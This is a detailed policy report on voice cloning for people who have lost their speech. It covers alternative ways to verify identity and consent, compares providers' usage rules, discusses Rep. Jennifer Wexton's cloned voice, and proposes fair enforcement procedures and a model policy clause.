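ElevenLabs' safety pages give no figure for how often its voice check turns away the right person. The older page does give accuracy figures for a different tool, which detects whether audio came from ElevenLabs. It reported that, on unmodified samples, 99% of the clips the tool flagged were from ElevenLabs (precision) and that the tool caught 80% of ElevenLabs clips (recall).

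PatientDesk AI has the right kind of figure for its Turkish check, but it comes from a test on 13 speakers. No service appears to have published a rate for actual customers with speech loss.

European law requires some reporting. ElevenLabs' *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* states that the company publishes transparency reports on content moderation, gives reasons when it restricts content or an account, and lets users complain. The older safety page gave EU users six months to appeal. Esser lives in Britain, outside the EU, so those rights may not have covered her. Counts of moderation decisions would probably also miss people like Todd Neva, who failed a voice check several times without anyone restricting his account.

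Even good figures on bans and appeals would not settle the question. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models and has no part in these cases, publishes more of these figures than most companies. It banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). About 11% of appeals succeeded, but only 0.4% of all bans were overturned.

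The share of bans that were wrong depends on how many of the 96 or 97% of account holders who didn't appeal were wrongly banned. If the company was right about all of them, the share is close to 0.4%. If it was wrong about them as often as about those who appealed, the share is about 11%. Neither percentage is a false refusal rate, because calculating one requires the number of legitimate users, which the ban figures don't include.

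The refusal rate for people with speech loss is unknown because published records don't show how many have tried to clone their voices or how many were refused. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5,000 have tried ElevenLabs' check. Three published refusals would be consistent with a true total of three, a rate of 0.06%, or 1,500, a rate of 30%.

The known cases are also a skewed sample. All four people ended up with a working clone. ElevenLabs had more reason to write about Vlieg than about a customer it had turned away for good. A national magazine covered Esser's ban, but few people who can't speak have a reporter they can contact. Todd Neva's abandoned first attempt is public only because his wife writes a column.

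## How to build a second route for people who cannot pass

A service uses a live reading to establish within seconds whose voice is in the uploaded recordings, whether the customer is that person, and whether they agree to the clone. A second route lets people who cannot pass this check prove they are entitled to the clone with other evidence, which has to establish the same three things. A doctor's letter explains why the customer can't do the reading, but it doesn't establish any of the three.

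### Manual review

The obvious alternative to the software is to have a member of staff verify the person. According to an old general guide to its voices, ElevenLabs gives customers ten seconds to read the text aloud and five attempts to pass, though these limits may have changed. After the fifth failure, customers have to ask the help centre for manual verification. Someone who speaks at 50 words a minute can read about eight words in ten seconds.

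TalkLink, the New Zealand partner, describes a better arrangement in its May 2026 instructions. The verification screen has a button for manual verification, so people whose voices have changed since the recordings don't need to tire themselves out on readings that can't succeed. Any service could copy this with little effort by asking, before the microphone comes on, whether the person can read a phrase aloud.

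According to ElevenLabs' *Request PVC manual verification*, applicants can add a text to their documents and could use it to explain where the recordings came from. The drawback is that strangers at a company read their personal papers.

Impostors can also persuade reviewers to approve a clone, for example by claiming that a dying relative needs the voice by tonight. Some real applicants will be in that situation, so the company should review urgent cases first but require the usual evidence, and have a second person check doubtful ones. A review can still meet a deadline, as when staff approved Marco van Hylckama Vlieg's clone in time for his talk.

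### A statement from a clinician or charity

Reviewers at a software company can't easily judge a medical letter, so some of the work can go to people who can. ElevenLabs does this in its Impact Program, which gives free accounts to people with permanent speech loss through partner organisations, mostly charities. The International Alliance of ALS/MND Associations' *How To Apply for the ElevenLabs Impact Program*, a guide from March 2026, sets out the procedure:

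1. The applicant opens a free ElevenLabs account, without entering card details, and selects "Apply for Impact Program".
2. They choose a partner that covers their country and condition.
3. The site opens a ready-made email to that partner in the applicant's own email program. The applicant attaches evidence of the condition, such as a doctor's letter, and adds the name and email address of a speech pathologist or other health professional.
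4. After sending it, they return to the ElevenLabs page and click a button to confirm.
5. The partner approves the application or rejects it with a reason, usually within a day or two. An approved account becomes a Pro account at the next login.

According to the guide, ElevenLabs never sees the application or the medical evidence. This is sensible because the company only needs to know that the partner approved the application. Bridging Voice, the partner for Americans with ALS, allows itself three days to reply.

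Approval does not change the voice check, however. Bridging Voice approved Todd Neva within a few days on the strength of his doctor's documents, as Neva reports, and he still had to make several attempts at the reading. TalkLink treats verification as a later step, for which people who can't do the reading send a second set of papers, this time to ElevenLabs. The two procedures compare as follows:

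| | Free licence | Manual voice verification |
|---|---|---|
| What it decides | Whether the person gets a free account | Whether the professional clone can go ahead |
| Who decides | The partner | ElevenLabs |
| What the applicant sends | Evidence of the condition, a clinician's contact details | Photo ID, evidence of the condition, a signed consent form |
| Whether ElevenLabs sees the medical evidence | No | Yes |
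| Time for a decision | A day or two | Not stated |

So the people who have lost the most speech go through the second procedure without the privacy protection of the first. They also wait longer because, according to the Scott-Morgan Foundation, ElevenLabs doesn't start training the clone until it has approved the request.

The partner determines whether people who still speak normally can get a licence. The March guide requires a condition that has already changed or taken away the applicant's speech, which would rule out someone with newly diagnosed ALS and a healthy voice. But Bridging Voice offers the licence to anyone with ALS in the United States, and TalkLink's separate instructions for people whose voices haven't started to change require only proof of diagnosis. Neva's speech had changed by the time he applied, so his case doesn't show whether someone with a healthy voice would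 be accepted. Someone still waiting for a diagnosis seems unable to get a licence, although the RCSLT wants therapists to accept such people for voice banking.

Partners also differ on which conditions they accept. ElevenLabs lists TalkLink as covering all conditions that affect the voice, but TalkLink's *Eleven Labs* (2025) lists seven conditions, including motor neurone disease, stroke and laryngectomy but not cerebral palsy, and limits eligibility to adults living in New Zealand. ElevenLabs directs people with unlisted diagnoses to a partnership at University College London, which takes applications from anywhere.

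In this kind of attestation, the applicant supplies both the letter and the clinician's address, so an impostor could invent a clinician and answer the partner's questions in the clinician's name. A partner can guard against this by finding the clinician in a professional register or hospital directory and writing to the address listed there.

Medical letters also tend to contain far more than a cloning service needs. A neurologist's letter may cover prognosis, medication and family history. One sentence from a clinician stating that the patient can't reliably read a phrase aloud would be enough for the voice check. A charity might reasonably ask for the diagnosis when it decides who gets a free licence, but the reviewer who checks the voice doesn't need it.

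ElevenLabs could go further and let the partner, which has already seen the medical evidence, confirm that evidence to the verification team. An older procedure for Acapela's voices is a partial precedent. The MND Association approves the patient's account and later logs into Acapela's portal to approve the creation of the voice. The second approval releases the charity's funding and doesn't confirm whose voice it is. Still, the procedure lets a charity take part in a provider's approval process without the patient sending everything twice.

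A therapist who heard the patient speak before an operation can offer much stronger evidence than a diagnosis, because she can say that the voice in the recording is his. But she can't make the clone for him with the free account ElevenLabs gives clinicians for demonstrations, because the company's *Restoring voices, restoring identity* rules out that use.

### Linking a person to old recordings

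TalkLink tells applicants that ElevenLabs needs proof that the voice in the recordings is theirs. It lists a passport, a medical letter and a consent form, which show who the applicant is, that they are ill and that they agree, but not what they sound like. If reviewers checked only these documents, a woman with a genuine diagnosis could pass off her sister's recordings as her own. ElevenLabs' reviewers may well check more than the instructions mention.

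The missing evidence is at least one recording whose speaker somebody else can identify. Todd Neva's audiobook would do, as would a training video if an employer confirms who is speaking. According to TalkLink, people who banked their voices can also ask companies such as Acapela for their recordings. The company's records should show who made them and when.

Speaker verification becomes useful again here. The voice in recordings of old lessons by Maria, the invented teacher with ALS, matched closely from one recording to the next. If her school confirmed that she taught one of the lessons, the software could check that the same woman was speaking in the rest, without needing a sample of her present speech.

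Many families have only voicemails and home videos, with nobody outside the family to confirm who is speaking. If a video shows the person's face as they talk, it can be matched to their passport photograph. If there is no such video, two people who know the applicant could sign a statement. One of them should come from outside the household, because relatives might be involved in a fraud.

Preparing the recordings can also destroy evidence. TalkLink advises people with very short clips to copy and paste them until the file reaches ten minutes, and to cut out other voices and background noise. This is good advice for making a clone, but a reviewer can learn very little from the resulting file about where it came from. Applicants should keep the originals and send one of them, cut to a short passage if it includes private family conversation.

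An impostor can supply well-documented recordings of a public speaker, because the internet is full of dated videos that name the speaker. Requiring an identity document helps prevent this by making applicants show that they are the person named in the video. A forged or stolen passport is harder to use if a reviewer compares the photograph with the applicant's live face.

### Consent without speech

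Consent can be typed, signed or given on video. A typed message is the easiest for most people who use a communication device, and it discloses almost nothing about them, but anyone holding the device can send one. Accepting only a typed declaration would therefore give no more protection than asking users to tick a box. The Consumer Federation of America would object to that, given its complaint that Speechify sells cloning with "virtually no safeguards against misuse".

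A signature is little better as proof and harder for some people to give. Todd Neva, who is paralysed below the neck, can't sign with a pen. If a form requires an ink signature, a relative may sign for him, and a relative's signature is worse evidence than a name he has typed himself.

A video call would come closest to replacing the live reading. The applicant could consent with their eyes as follows:

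1. The reviewer compares the applicant's face with the identity document.
2. The reviewer asks a question that the applicant could not have prepared for, such as what is on the table beside the bed.
3. The applicant types the answer on their usual device, with the camera showing both their face and the screen.
4. The reviewer asks whether they want the clone and what they will use it for.

The unexpected question serves the same purpose as the new phrase in a live reading, because a stranger can't answer it with an old video. The call needs to be unhurried, since at the 8 to 20 words a minute that Cave gives for communication aids, a 25-word consent statement takes between 75 seconds and just over three minutes. People who can't spell out an answer could look up for yes and down for no, and the reviewer could ask each question twice, in opposite forms, to catch accidental answers.

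A helper who is off camera might prompt or pressure the applicant, so the reviewer should offer a few minutes alone if the applicant can safely be left. An impostor might also use a convincing fake video, which is harder to produce if the reviewer asks for something unplanned that the applicant is able to do. For example, many people who can't turn their heads could move their eyes to the left.

The call may show a person in bed with a ventilator, which is a considerable intrusion on their privacy. A company could delete the video after deciding and keep only a note of what the reviewer saw. The video call is a proposal, as ElevenLabs' partners describe a form for manual verification but no call. A little evidence suggests that people would welcome it. Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, interviewed blind people in the United States about identity checks. One had shown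 credentials to a company's employee over a video call. This "worked well", but companies almost never offered it.

### When someone else has to consent

A helper who uploads files on a person's instructions is still helping that person clone their own voice. A representative makes the decision for the person, which requires much better evidence. Services should ask whether the applicant is a helper or a representative, because relatives will often tick whichever box comes first.

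ElevenLabs states that customers can make professional clones only of their own voices, even if another person consents to being cloned. A wife who sets up an account for her husband should therefore open it in his name and say that she is helping him. In the second-hand story Neva retells, the company also asked the wife to prove her own identity, which seems reasonable because she would be able to use the voice.

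The harder case is a person who can't make the decision. The RCSLT asks therapists to consider patients' cognition, which can change over the course of a disease. But people easily mistake difficulty communicating for an inability to decide. A man with aphasia after a stroke may understand what a voice clone is but be unable to type a sentence about it. Before accepting a representative, a service could ask a therapist whether he can consent using pictures and yes-or-no questions.

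If the owner of the voice can't decide for himself, his representative should show legal authority to decide for him. Whether a power of attorney or a court order covers a person's voice depends on its wording and on local law, so a reviewer may need legal advice. Providing these papers is a heavy burden and may reveal the family's finances. This option is also riskier than the others, because the person best placed to get a clone may already handle the owner's money. A relative could use the voice to empty an account or to "confirm" a change to a will. The company could notify a second person, such as the therapist, when it creates the clone, and restrict the clone to the owner's communication device. It should also end the representative's control if the owner becomes able to decide again.

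People with a progressive disease can avoid some of this by making decisions about their voice clone in advance. The RCSLT recommends early contact with a therapist partly because patients can then discuss advance decisions while talking is still easy. A patient could document what they want the clone for and name the person who may manage it later.

Children need a parent's consent and should have a say themselves. Notta, a transcription company whose accessibility programme provides ElevenLabs licences, requires parental consent for applicants under 18. TalkLink excludes them. An impostor could pose as a parent, so providers have good reason to ask for a birth certificate or a school's confirmation, though each reveals more about the child.

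Bill, who donated his voice to his cousin Brian, can pass any check himself because the voice is his. Under ElevenLabs' rules, he would make and verify the clone on his own account and then share it with Brian, but he would presumably have to pay for the account, since he has no speech loss.

### Verifying before speech changes

If people pass the live reading while they still can, they need no medical papers for the voice check, though they may need a diagnosis to get a free licence. Their main burden is making the recording. ElevenLabs recommends at least 30 minutes of good audio for a professional clone, while TalkLink gives a minimum of ten.

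For people who don't want to make a clone while they are well, a service could separate the check from the cloning. A woman with a new diagnosis would read the verification phrase, and the company would record that the voice in her old files is hers. She could then make the clone two years later without speaking. The company would have to keep some biometric data in the meantime, which she might dislike, and anyone who broke into her account could claim the clone. To reduce that risk, the company could ask for a new typed confirmation before making the clone and send a warning to a second address she had chosen.

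This does not help people who lose their speech without warning or who hear about voice banking too late, so a service would still need the other options.

### Limits that make an easier entry safer

A service can accept weaker proof at the start if the resulting clone is harder to misuse. How much weaker the proof can be depends partly on what else the company sells. ElevenLabs lets customers make an instant clone after declaring that they have permission, so an impostor has little reason to forge a passport and a neurologist's letter unless he wants a more accurate clone. If a company requires a live reading for every other clone, the second route could well become the easiest one for impostors to use.

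Sharing is the simplest thing to restrict. By default, only the account holder can use a professional clone on ElevenLabs. But ElevenLabs' *How do I share a voice?* explains that owners can publish a professional clone in a public library, where they earn money when others use it, or create a link that anyone can use to add the voice to their own account. A company could disable both options for voices it had approved based on documents. Few people who want the clone for conversation would mind, but Bill and Brian would, so the company should still allow sharing with a named person, which ElevenLabs already offers through shared workspaces.

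Tying the voice to one account also limits the damage. ElevenLabs doesn't let customers download a clone, but other software can use it with an API key, a long password that identifies the account. TalkLink tells users to create a key that can generate speech and view the list of voices and account information, but not change them. Someone who copied such a key from a tablet could speak in the owner's voice until the owner cancelled the key, but shouldn't be able to publish the voice.

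A stricter company could allow only registered devices. This would suit a person who always uses the same tablet, but it could leave them without a voice if the tablet breaks. The company would need to allow a spare and replace a lost device within hours.

ElevenLabs says it can trace all the audio it generates to the user responsible, which helps after a fraud has happened. A person approved through manual review has given the company a passport, so investigators would have a better lead than with a customer who had only ticked a box. But tracing depends on somebody noticing the fraud and sending in the audio, and it won't return the money. The partners' pages include no figures for misuse by people approved this way, so how much these limits reduce the risk still needs to be measured.

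### How a second route can exclude people

Accessibility standards support offering an alternative. Under EN 301 549, the European standard for accessible digital products, a product may not use a single biological characteristic as its only means of identifying a user. A service that accepts only a voice match seems to conflict with this rule, though a company might argue that it is checking consent rather than identifying a user. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's digital identity guidelines describe trained staff who can decide cases that don't fit the normal procedure, and people who vouch for an applicant. These roles correspond closely to manual review and attestation.

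The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the main international standard for websites, are less helpful. Their rule on accessible authentication deals with memory tests and puzzles, so it probably doesn't cover reading aloud. Another rule requires websites to let users extend most time limits, but it exempts limits that are essential to the task. A cloning company could argue that a ten-second limit is essential because it gives an impostor no time to prepare a fake.

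An alternative can formally meet a standard and still be unusable. Oommen and Sharma studied 219 Reddit posts and interviewed 16 blind and partially sighted people (13 in one of their tables) about proving their identity to government services. One participant lost access to her benefits account because the system rejected every photograph she took of her ID. It gave no usable explanation and no other way to get in. A cloning service that replaces the spoken phrase with a photograph of a passport would shut her out too, and it would be difficult for anyone who can't hold a phone steady.

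People who can't pass a security check look for workarounds that tend to be less secure. Interview participants described saying their Social Security numbers aloud in a waiting room because they couldn't read the screen. In voice cloning, a man who can't pass might give his password to a nephew or ask his brother to read the phrase. He could lose his account as a result, since ElevenLabs' *Can I share an AI-generated voice in the Voice Library?* warns that evading voice verification might lead to a permanent ban. The interviews can't show how common such workarounds are, but they are a good reason to treat an unusable check as a security problem too.

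Small steps can stop someone. Several of Oommen and Sharma's participants got stuck when they had to leave a page to fetch a code from their email and returned to find the page had expired. The Impact Program also sends people to their email and back. If they don't click the final button, which may be out of sight at the bottom of the screen, the partner never receives the application. A person who types with their eyes could easily miss the button and wait for a reply that isn't coming. The site could save the application without the extra click, or at least send a reminder.

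Repeated checks add to the burden, and participants complained of having to prove the same things at every call or appointment. ElevenLabs' free licences run for five years, and if an account drops to a plan without professional cloning, the clone stays in the account but the owner can't use it. Nobody who has had their larynx removed should need a new medical letter to keep using their cloned voice.

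A second route designed around speech loss can exclude deaf people. In *Seeing the Voice, Preserving the Self*, Atemnkeng, Boudreault and colleagues (2026) worked with 27 participants on speech synthesis for deaf users. They note that some deaf people may want to clone their own voices because speaking is exhausting. They also cite research in which commercial speech recognition got more than 70% of words wrong even for highly intelligible deaf speakers. A deaf person's voice might match their own recordings very well, and they might fail only because the software misheard the phrase. They can't prove speech loss because they haven't lost any speech, but a member of staff could listen to the reading and confirm the words.

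A service may also ask the owner to listen to the finished clone and approve it. Atemnkeng and colleagues point out that voice tools generally rely on users being able to judge the result by ear. A deaf customer should be able to choose someone they trust to listen for them.

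## How to write a usage policy that permits self-cloning and forbids impersonation

A company's usage policy can exclude people who cannot read a phrase aloud, even if the company gives them another way to prove that a voice is theirs. For example, a reviewer may be satisfied that a woman with ALS is the speaker in her old recordings but be unable to approve the clone because the policy bars old recordings.

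Rules on copying voices usually depend on whether the voice's owner consented, whether the result will deceive anyone, whose voice it is, or where the audio came from. Self-cloning satisfies a consent rule by definition. It normally satisfies a deception rule too, because listeners know who is talking. A rule about whose voice it is or where the audio came from can forbid self-cloning even when the owner consents and nobody is deceived.

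### What the main providers' rules depend on

Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct (version 2.0, April 2025) binds companies that build products with Microsoft's AI services and requires them to pass some of its rules on to their own users. The code can therefore affect people who have never dealt with Microsoft. Microsoft (2025) reported that Tobii Dynavox, which makes communication devices, was adding Microsoft's synthetic voices to its products.

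The table compares the code with ElevenLabs' rules and four other documents: OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Apple's *Create a Personal Voice on your iPhone, iPad or Mac*, and the *Prohibited Use Policy for Generative AI Services* from LANDR, a music-software company.

| Provider | Rule | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No impersonation without explicit and valid consent | Consent |
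| Microsoft | No politicians' or officials' voices, even if they consent | Whose voice it is |
| Microsoft | Users of outside apps may clone only their own voices, from new recordings | Whose voice it is and where the audio came from |
| ElevenLabs | Professional clones only of one's own voice; no voices on the blocked list | Whose voice it is |
| OpenAI | No use of a person's voice without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic | Consent and deception |
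| Google | No undisclosed impersonation, of the living or the dead, in order to deceive | Deception |
| Apple | Only one's own voice, for personal, non-commercial use | Whose voice it is and what it is for |
| LANDR | No copying "the voice of another person" without consent or legal right | Consent |

Google's rule is the easiest on people with speech loss, since someone who speaks in their own voice isn't trying to pass for anyone else. But Google has to judge intent, often after the audio is already circulating. OpenAI's rule is easier to apply because it depends only on the voice owner's consent. OpenAI has a stricter rule for Prompt-to-Voice, a tool that makes synthetic voices from written descriptions. Its *Service terms* (2026) forbid using the tool to reproduce anyone's voice without express consent and all necessary rights, whether or not listeners could be confused.

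LANDR's rule covers only "another person", so self-cloning falls outside it and the customer doesn't have to prove an exception.

Apple's limit to non-commercial use could cause trouble for people who use their cloned voice at work. A developer's forum post, *AVSpeechSynthesizer system voices (SLA clarification)*, quotes the iOS 18 licence, which permits only non-commercial use of Personal Voice. The Czech lecturer who gives prepared lectures in his synthetic voice would have to guess whether paid teaching counts as commercial. Apple probably meant to exclude uses such as advertising and audiobooks, and could state this in the licence.

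### Microsoft's ban on politicians' voices

Microsoft's code forbids customers to imitate how a politician or government official sounds or looks, "even with their consent". Version 2.0 appears to be current, because Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026), which covers its product terms up to 15 November 2026, mentions no replacement. The summary records that Microsoft confirmed in June 2026 that the code applies to customers' use of other developers' models on its Azure platform.

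The ban predates the Biden robocalls. iStart's *Digital speech gets neural overhaul* quotes it while reporting on the 2021 launch of Custom Neural Voice, Microsoft's voice-cloning product for businesses. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech*, which the present code replaced, also barred the use of synthetic voices to lend authority to political content. Microsoft dropped that sentence in 2025 but kept the ban.

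There is a serious case for forbidding clones of politicians' voices even when they consent, because their consent doesn't protect voters, who are the people at risk. A candidate might approve 100,000 phone calls in which she seems to greet each voter personally. Once the public knows she has an authorised clone, she can also dismiss an embarrassing genuine recording as synthetic.

Consent is also hard to check during a campaign. An aide may claim to have it, or a rival may forge it, and the company may have only a few hours to decide. ElevenLabs banned the account behind the Biden audio only after the calls had gone out. Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024) reports that five of the company's 40 staff worked on moderation, while its platform had produced more than 100 years of audio in 12 months. Five people listening for 2,000 hours a year each could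 hear about 1% of that. A flat ban avoids these problems, and it spares the company from deciding which politicians deserve an exception, when refusals will look partisan.

These arguments support extra checks on public figures and a ban on automated campaigning. They are much weaker grounds for refusing a known person who has lost her speech and wants to talk. The code's only exception is for safety testing, so she can't apply for an exception. The code also doesn't define "politicians" or "government officials". A parish councillor might count, as might the government psychologist in Prague who uses a synthetic voice at work. Read literally, the ban also covers non-political speech, such as a senator's conversations with her husband.

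Microsoft's general digital safety policy already has a narrower rule that would achieve most of what the flat ban does. It prohibits AI-generated election content that deceptively fakes or alters a person's voice. That would have covered the New Hampshire calls without restricting a disabled politician's own words. However, Microsoft would have to judge what counts as deceptive, which it doesn't have to do under the flat ban.

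### The bar on old recordings

The second clause applies when a developer offers voice features to people outside its organisation. The developer must use technical controls to block existing recordings and must generate a new script each time a user records. Microsoft's earlier code applied these requirements only to its personal voice product. The 2025 version extends them to personalised and AI-generated voice features in general.

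Microsoft can't supervise every small company that builds an app with its software. Many of these companies have no staff who could tell a genuine medical letter from a forged one, and people with speech loss have good reason not to want a dozen start-ups storing their passports and diagnoses. An app can instead accept only a new recording of the user reading a new text. This is cheaper than most safeguards and harder to talk one's way around, because the developer never has to judge anyone's story. It also stops a thief from using existing recordings, which are available for almost everyone online or on somebody's phone.

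However, for a person who has already lost their speech, the clause rules out every recording of the voice they want back. Better evidence doesn't help, because the developer would break the clause by accepting the recordings. Someone with dysarthria could clone only their present speech.

The clause has one gap, which is that it covers only outside users. An employer could clone an employee's voice for her from old training videos without violating the clause. But Microsoft's *Personal voice overview* lists a spoken statement from the speaker as a requirement for both of the company's cloning products, so an employee who can't speak wouldn't qualify for either.

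Microsoft's documents are also inconsistent about whether these customers may use its cloned voices. The *Transparency note*, as it stood in July 2025, approves Custom Neural Voice for helping people with speech impairments communicate. But it allows personal voice in apps only if the voice doesn't read "user-generated or open-ended content", and the purpose of an AAC device is to read whatever the user types. The *MAI-Voice-1 Model Card* (2026), which covers a newer speech model with cloning through personal voice, lists support for people with speech impairments among the model's main uses. A developer of communication software would need written confirmation from Microsoft about whether this use is allowed.

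A small change to Microsoft's policy would keep most of the protection. Microsoft could still bar old recordings by default but accept them once a trained reviewer, at Microsoft or a partner charity, has linked them to the customer. Developers would see only the reviewer's decision, not the customer's documents.

### Jennifer Wexton's speech

Jennifer Wexton, a Democratic congresswoman from Virginia, learned in 2023 that she had progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare brain disease that affects movement and speech. By May 2024 she was giving remarks in the House using an ordinary text-to-speech app. She told the Washington radio station WTOP that a politician who couldn't speak in public would soon be out of office (*Thanks to AI, Virginia Rep. Wexton has something to say*).

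Rep. Jennifer Wexton tried to bank her voice with an Apple program in late 2023, but Associated Press' *A neurological disorder stole her voice* reports that her disease had already changed it too much. ElevenLabs then saw her speak with a robotic voice and contacted her office. According to Michigan Public's *A neurological disease stole Rep. Jennifer Wexton's voice*, her staff sent the company more than an hour of floor speeches and other public appearances, and it built the clone in a few days. She used the clone to address the House on 25 July 2024. This was believed to be the first speech given there in an AI-cloned voice.

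Microsoft's rules would have forbidden the clone then, and would forbid it now, because she was a politician. If she had used an app offered to the public, the ban on old recordings would also have stopped her. Apple's written terms cover a person's own voice, but its program could not use her voice. A speech to Congress is also only arguably "personal" use.

Google's policy would have allowed Wexton to use an AI recreation of her voice in the House, because she didn't set out to deceive anyone and told the House that the recreation was speaking. LANDR's impersonation rule would not have applied to her own voice.

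As written, OpenAI's current policy would also allow it. *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits campaign messages produced at scale, including robocalls, but permits work that supports accessibility. She was giving a single speech to the House, not sending messages at scale, and she was not running again. But she might well have failed OpenAI's spoken consent check.

ElevenLabs allowed Wexton to clone her voice. GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott's AI voice speaking* reports that in February 2024 the company banned impersonations of candidates for president or prime minister in the US and Britain. The ban didn't affect Wexton, who was running for neither office. A presidential candidate with the same disease might have needed an exception from the company.

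Today her office might need ElevenLabs' permission to use the service. The company's *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) requires government entities, defined to include public authorities at any level, to get written approval first. That definition could easily cover a congressional office, though it's less clear that it would cover a member who opened a personal account.

The case shows that a politician's voice can be cloned responsibly. Wexton's team gave only three people access to the clone. But because the company made first contact, the case doesn't show what would have happened if a county official with the same disease had applied through the website. Wexton found the clone poor for ordinary conversation because it had learned from speeches and made everything sound like "some big proclamation".

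### What a clone may say

A policy also limits what customers may generate, and most of these limits are written as if the customer were making something to publish. Some have unintended results when applied to conversation. Microsoft prohibits content that "describes" non-consensual intimate activity, whether or not it is explicit. A woman who used her device to tell a nurse that a carer had sexually assaulted her would break that rule. The rule on suicide also covers descriptions, so a man with ALS could break it by telling his doctor that he has thought about ending his life. The ban on sexually suggestive content would apply to much of what spouses say to each other in private.

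OpenAI and Google have better wording on self-harm. OpenAI bars promoting or facilitating suicide and self-harm, and Google bars content that facilitates self-harm, so a patient can talk honestly to a doctor under either policy. By contrast, Voice Dream's *License agreement*, which covers the stock voices in the company's apps, forbids any use that may be considered vulgar or profane. On a communication aid, the same rule would forbid the curses that Sonya Sotinsky made sure to record before her surgery.

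There is a reasonable argument for treating everything a clone says as published content, because the provider can't tell who will hear it. Text meant for a husband and text meant for a stranger's voicemail reach the server in the same form, and the customer can record either and post it online. A threat in a cloned voice can frighten someone no matter who typed it. A single standard for all customers also costs little to run, and nobody has to disclose a disability to get normal treatment.

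A filter on an AAC user's device stops words before the listener hears them, which no telephone company does to its callers. The company's software, and sometimes its staff, also read what the user says to their spouse and their doctor. Microsoft advises that highly realistic voices may not be suitable for "personal messaging", which is what an AAC user needs a voice for.

On balance, a provider should treat live speech from a registered communication aid as private conversation and apply its publishing rules when the user exports or posts a file. Microsoft already does half of this by forbidding personal voice apps to let users share or publish the output. That restriction would suit many AAC users if they could also type anything and save phrases on their own device for offline use. Someone who performs comedy or gives speeches in a cloned voice could publish under the same rules as any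 other performer.

Treating live conversation as private carries a risk, because a distress scam is also a live conversation. The provider can act when a victim reports a call, and it can watch for high volume, since one person chatting through a tablet produces far fewer calls than the 9,581 in New Hampshire. But a single scam call to a grandmother would not stand out, so the checks at the time of cloning would have to prevent it.

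Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, wants cloning companies to store all the audio they generate. That would help investigators, but the companies would then have a recording of everything a person says through their clone. A watermark like the one Microsoft adds to personal voice output is less intrusive. It identifies which voice was used, so the company could trace a suspicious recording without storing users' conversations.

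Disclosure rules also need to account for AAC users. Microsoft requires its customers to disclose synthetic voices so that people don't think they are "interacting with a real person", but somebody talking to an AAC user is interacting with one. Telling strangers once that the voice is synthetic should be enough, since announcing it before every sentence would be too burdensome.

### What to do before cutting off a voice

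In their current enforcement terms, ElevenLabs, OpenAI and Google do not promise AAC users a reply by a set date or a working voice while they wait. ElevenLabs says it reviews possible violations in context and explains how to appeal. OpenAI also accepts appeals, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a mix of automated systems and human review.

Microsoft's terms are harsher. Developers must warn outside users that they can lose access immediately for breaking the terms, with no right to damages. Microsoft can also cut off the developer at its sole discretion, so a device maker's mistake could leave customers who had done nothing wrong without their cloned voices. In its advice on users with speech disorders, Microsoft suggests contracts that specify how long the voice will last, who owns it and how to delete it. Developers should also specify what happens during a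 dispute.

A fairer procedure would have four steps.

1. The company sends a warning that quotes the sentence and the rule, and asks for an explanation. An automatic flag should not count as an offence. If a filter wrongly flagged one sentence in a thousand, a rule of three strikes would suspend a person as talkative as Casey Harrell in about a week.
2. A trained member of staff reviews the case before any suspension, knowing that the customer uses the clone to talk. Human review alone isn't enough, since by Joyce Esser's account it was a human who banned her. The reviewer should write down the reason, and a second person should confirm it.
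3. The customer keeps a voice during the appeal. If the dispute is about content, the clone should go on working for live speech while the company blocks sharing and downloads. If there is good evidence that the voice belongs to someone else, the company should stop the clone at once and leave a stock voice in its place.
4. The company answers within two working days. If it misses the deadline in a dispute about content, it restores full access until it has decided.

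A two-day deadline is demanding for a small company, but the charities that approve ElevenLabs' free licences usually decide in a day or two. The deadline would apply only to customers who have told the company that they depend on the clone, which limits the number of cases.

### A model clause and five cases

The following clause is a proposal. It covers voices only, and a company would still need its ordinary rules on fraud, threats and campaigning.

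> (1) You may clone your own voice from new or old recordings, even if you hold public office. A helper may do this on your instructions. If you cannot pass our spoken check, we will accept other evidence. (2) You may not clone or use another person's voice without their permission. Permission covers only the uses they agreed to, and it continues after their death only if they said so. (3) You may not use any voice to make people believe that someone said or approved words they did not. (4) If you depend on a clone to talk, we will treat your live speech as private conversation. Before we suspend the clone, a staff member will review the case and give you the reason. You will keep a working voice while you appeal, and we will answer the appeal within two working days.

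The first case is a man with ALS who can no longer speak and uploads an old recording of his wedding speech. Rule 1 permits the clone, and he proves he is entitled to it through the second route. Once he has the clone, he can use it to swear as much as he likes.

His daughter may upload the file if he has asked her to. She may also type words that he spells out with his eyes, because he has approved them. If she later uses the clone to move money out of his bank account without his knowledge, she breaks rules 2 and 3, even though he agreed to the clone itself.

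The same rules apply to a public figure such as Wexton as to any other patient. Her staff may draft a speech, provided she approves it before the clone reads it. The company can ask for stronger evidence of her identity and turn off sharing. Rule 3 would not stop her from approving thousands of automated campaign calls in her own voice, so a company also needs a ban on robocalls like OpenAI's.

A widow who wants to clone her dead husband's voice is the hardest case. If he left permission and named her, rule 2 allows it. If he didn't, the company must refuse, although she may only want their children to hear him read a story. Google's rule would let her go ahead, since she isn't deceiving anyone. Apple is stricter than the model clause. Even the Legacy Contact, the person a user chooses to receive their data after death, can't access the user's Personal Voice. The argument for refusing is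 that he can't object and that whoever asks may stand to inherit. People who bank their voices can spare their families this problem by recording their wishes in the same session.

Finally, suppose a fraudster finds the wedding speech online, uploads it and claims to be the man with ALS. Rule 2 forbids the clone and rule 3 forbids the phone call he plans to make with it, but he will ignore both, so catching him depends on the evidence the company asks for. If the company approves the clone and the man's sister reports it, the fraudster may insist that he is disabled and demand a working voice under rule 4. The company can give him a stock voice, which won't help him impersonate her brother but would still let a real patient under mistaken suspicion ask for his medication.

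## Using a cloned voice under telephone rules, replica laws and fake-voice detection

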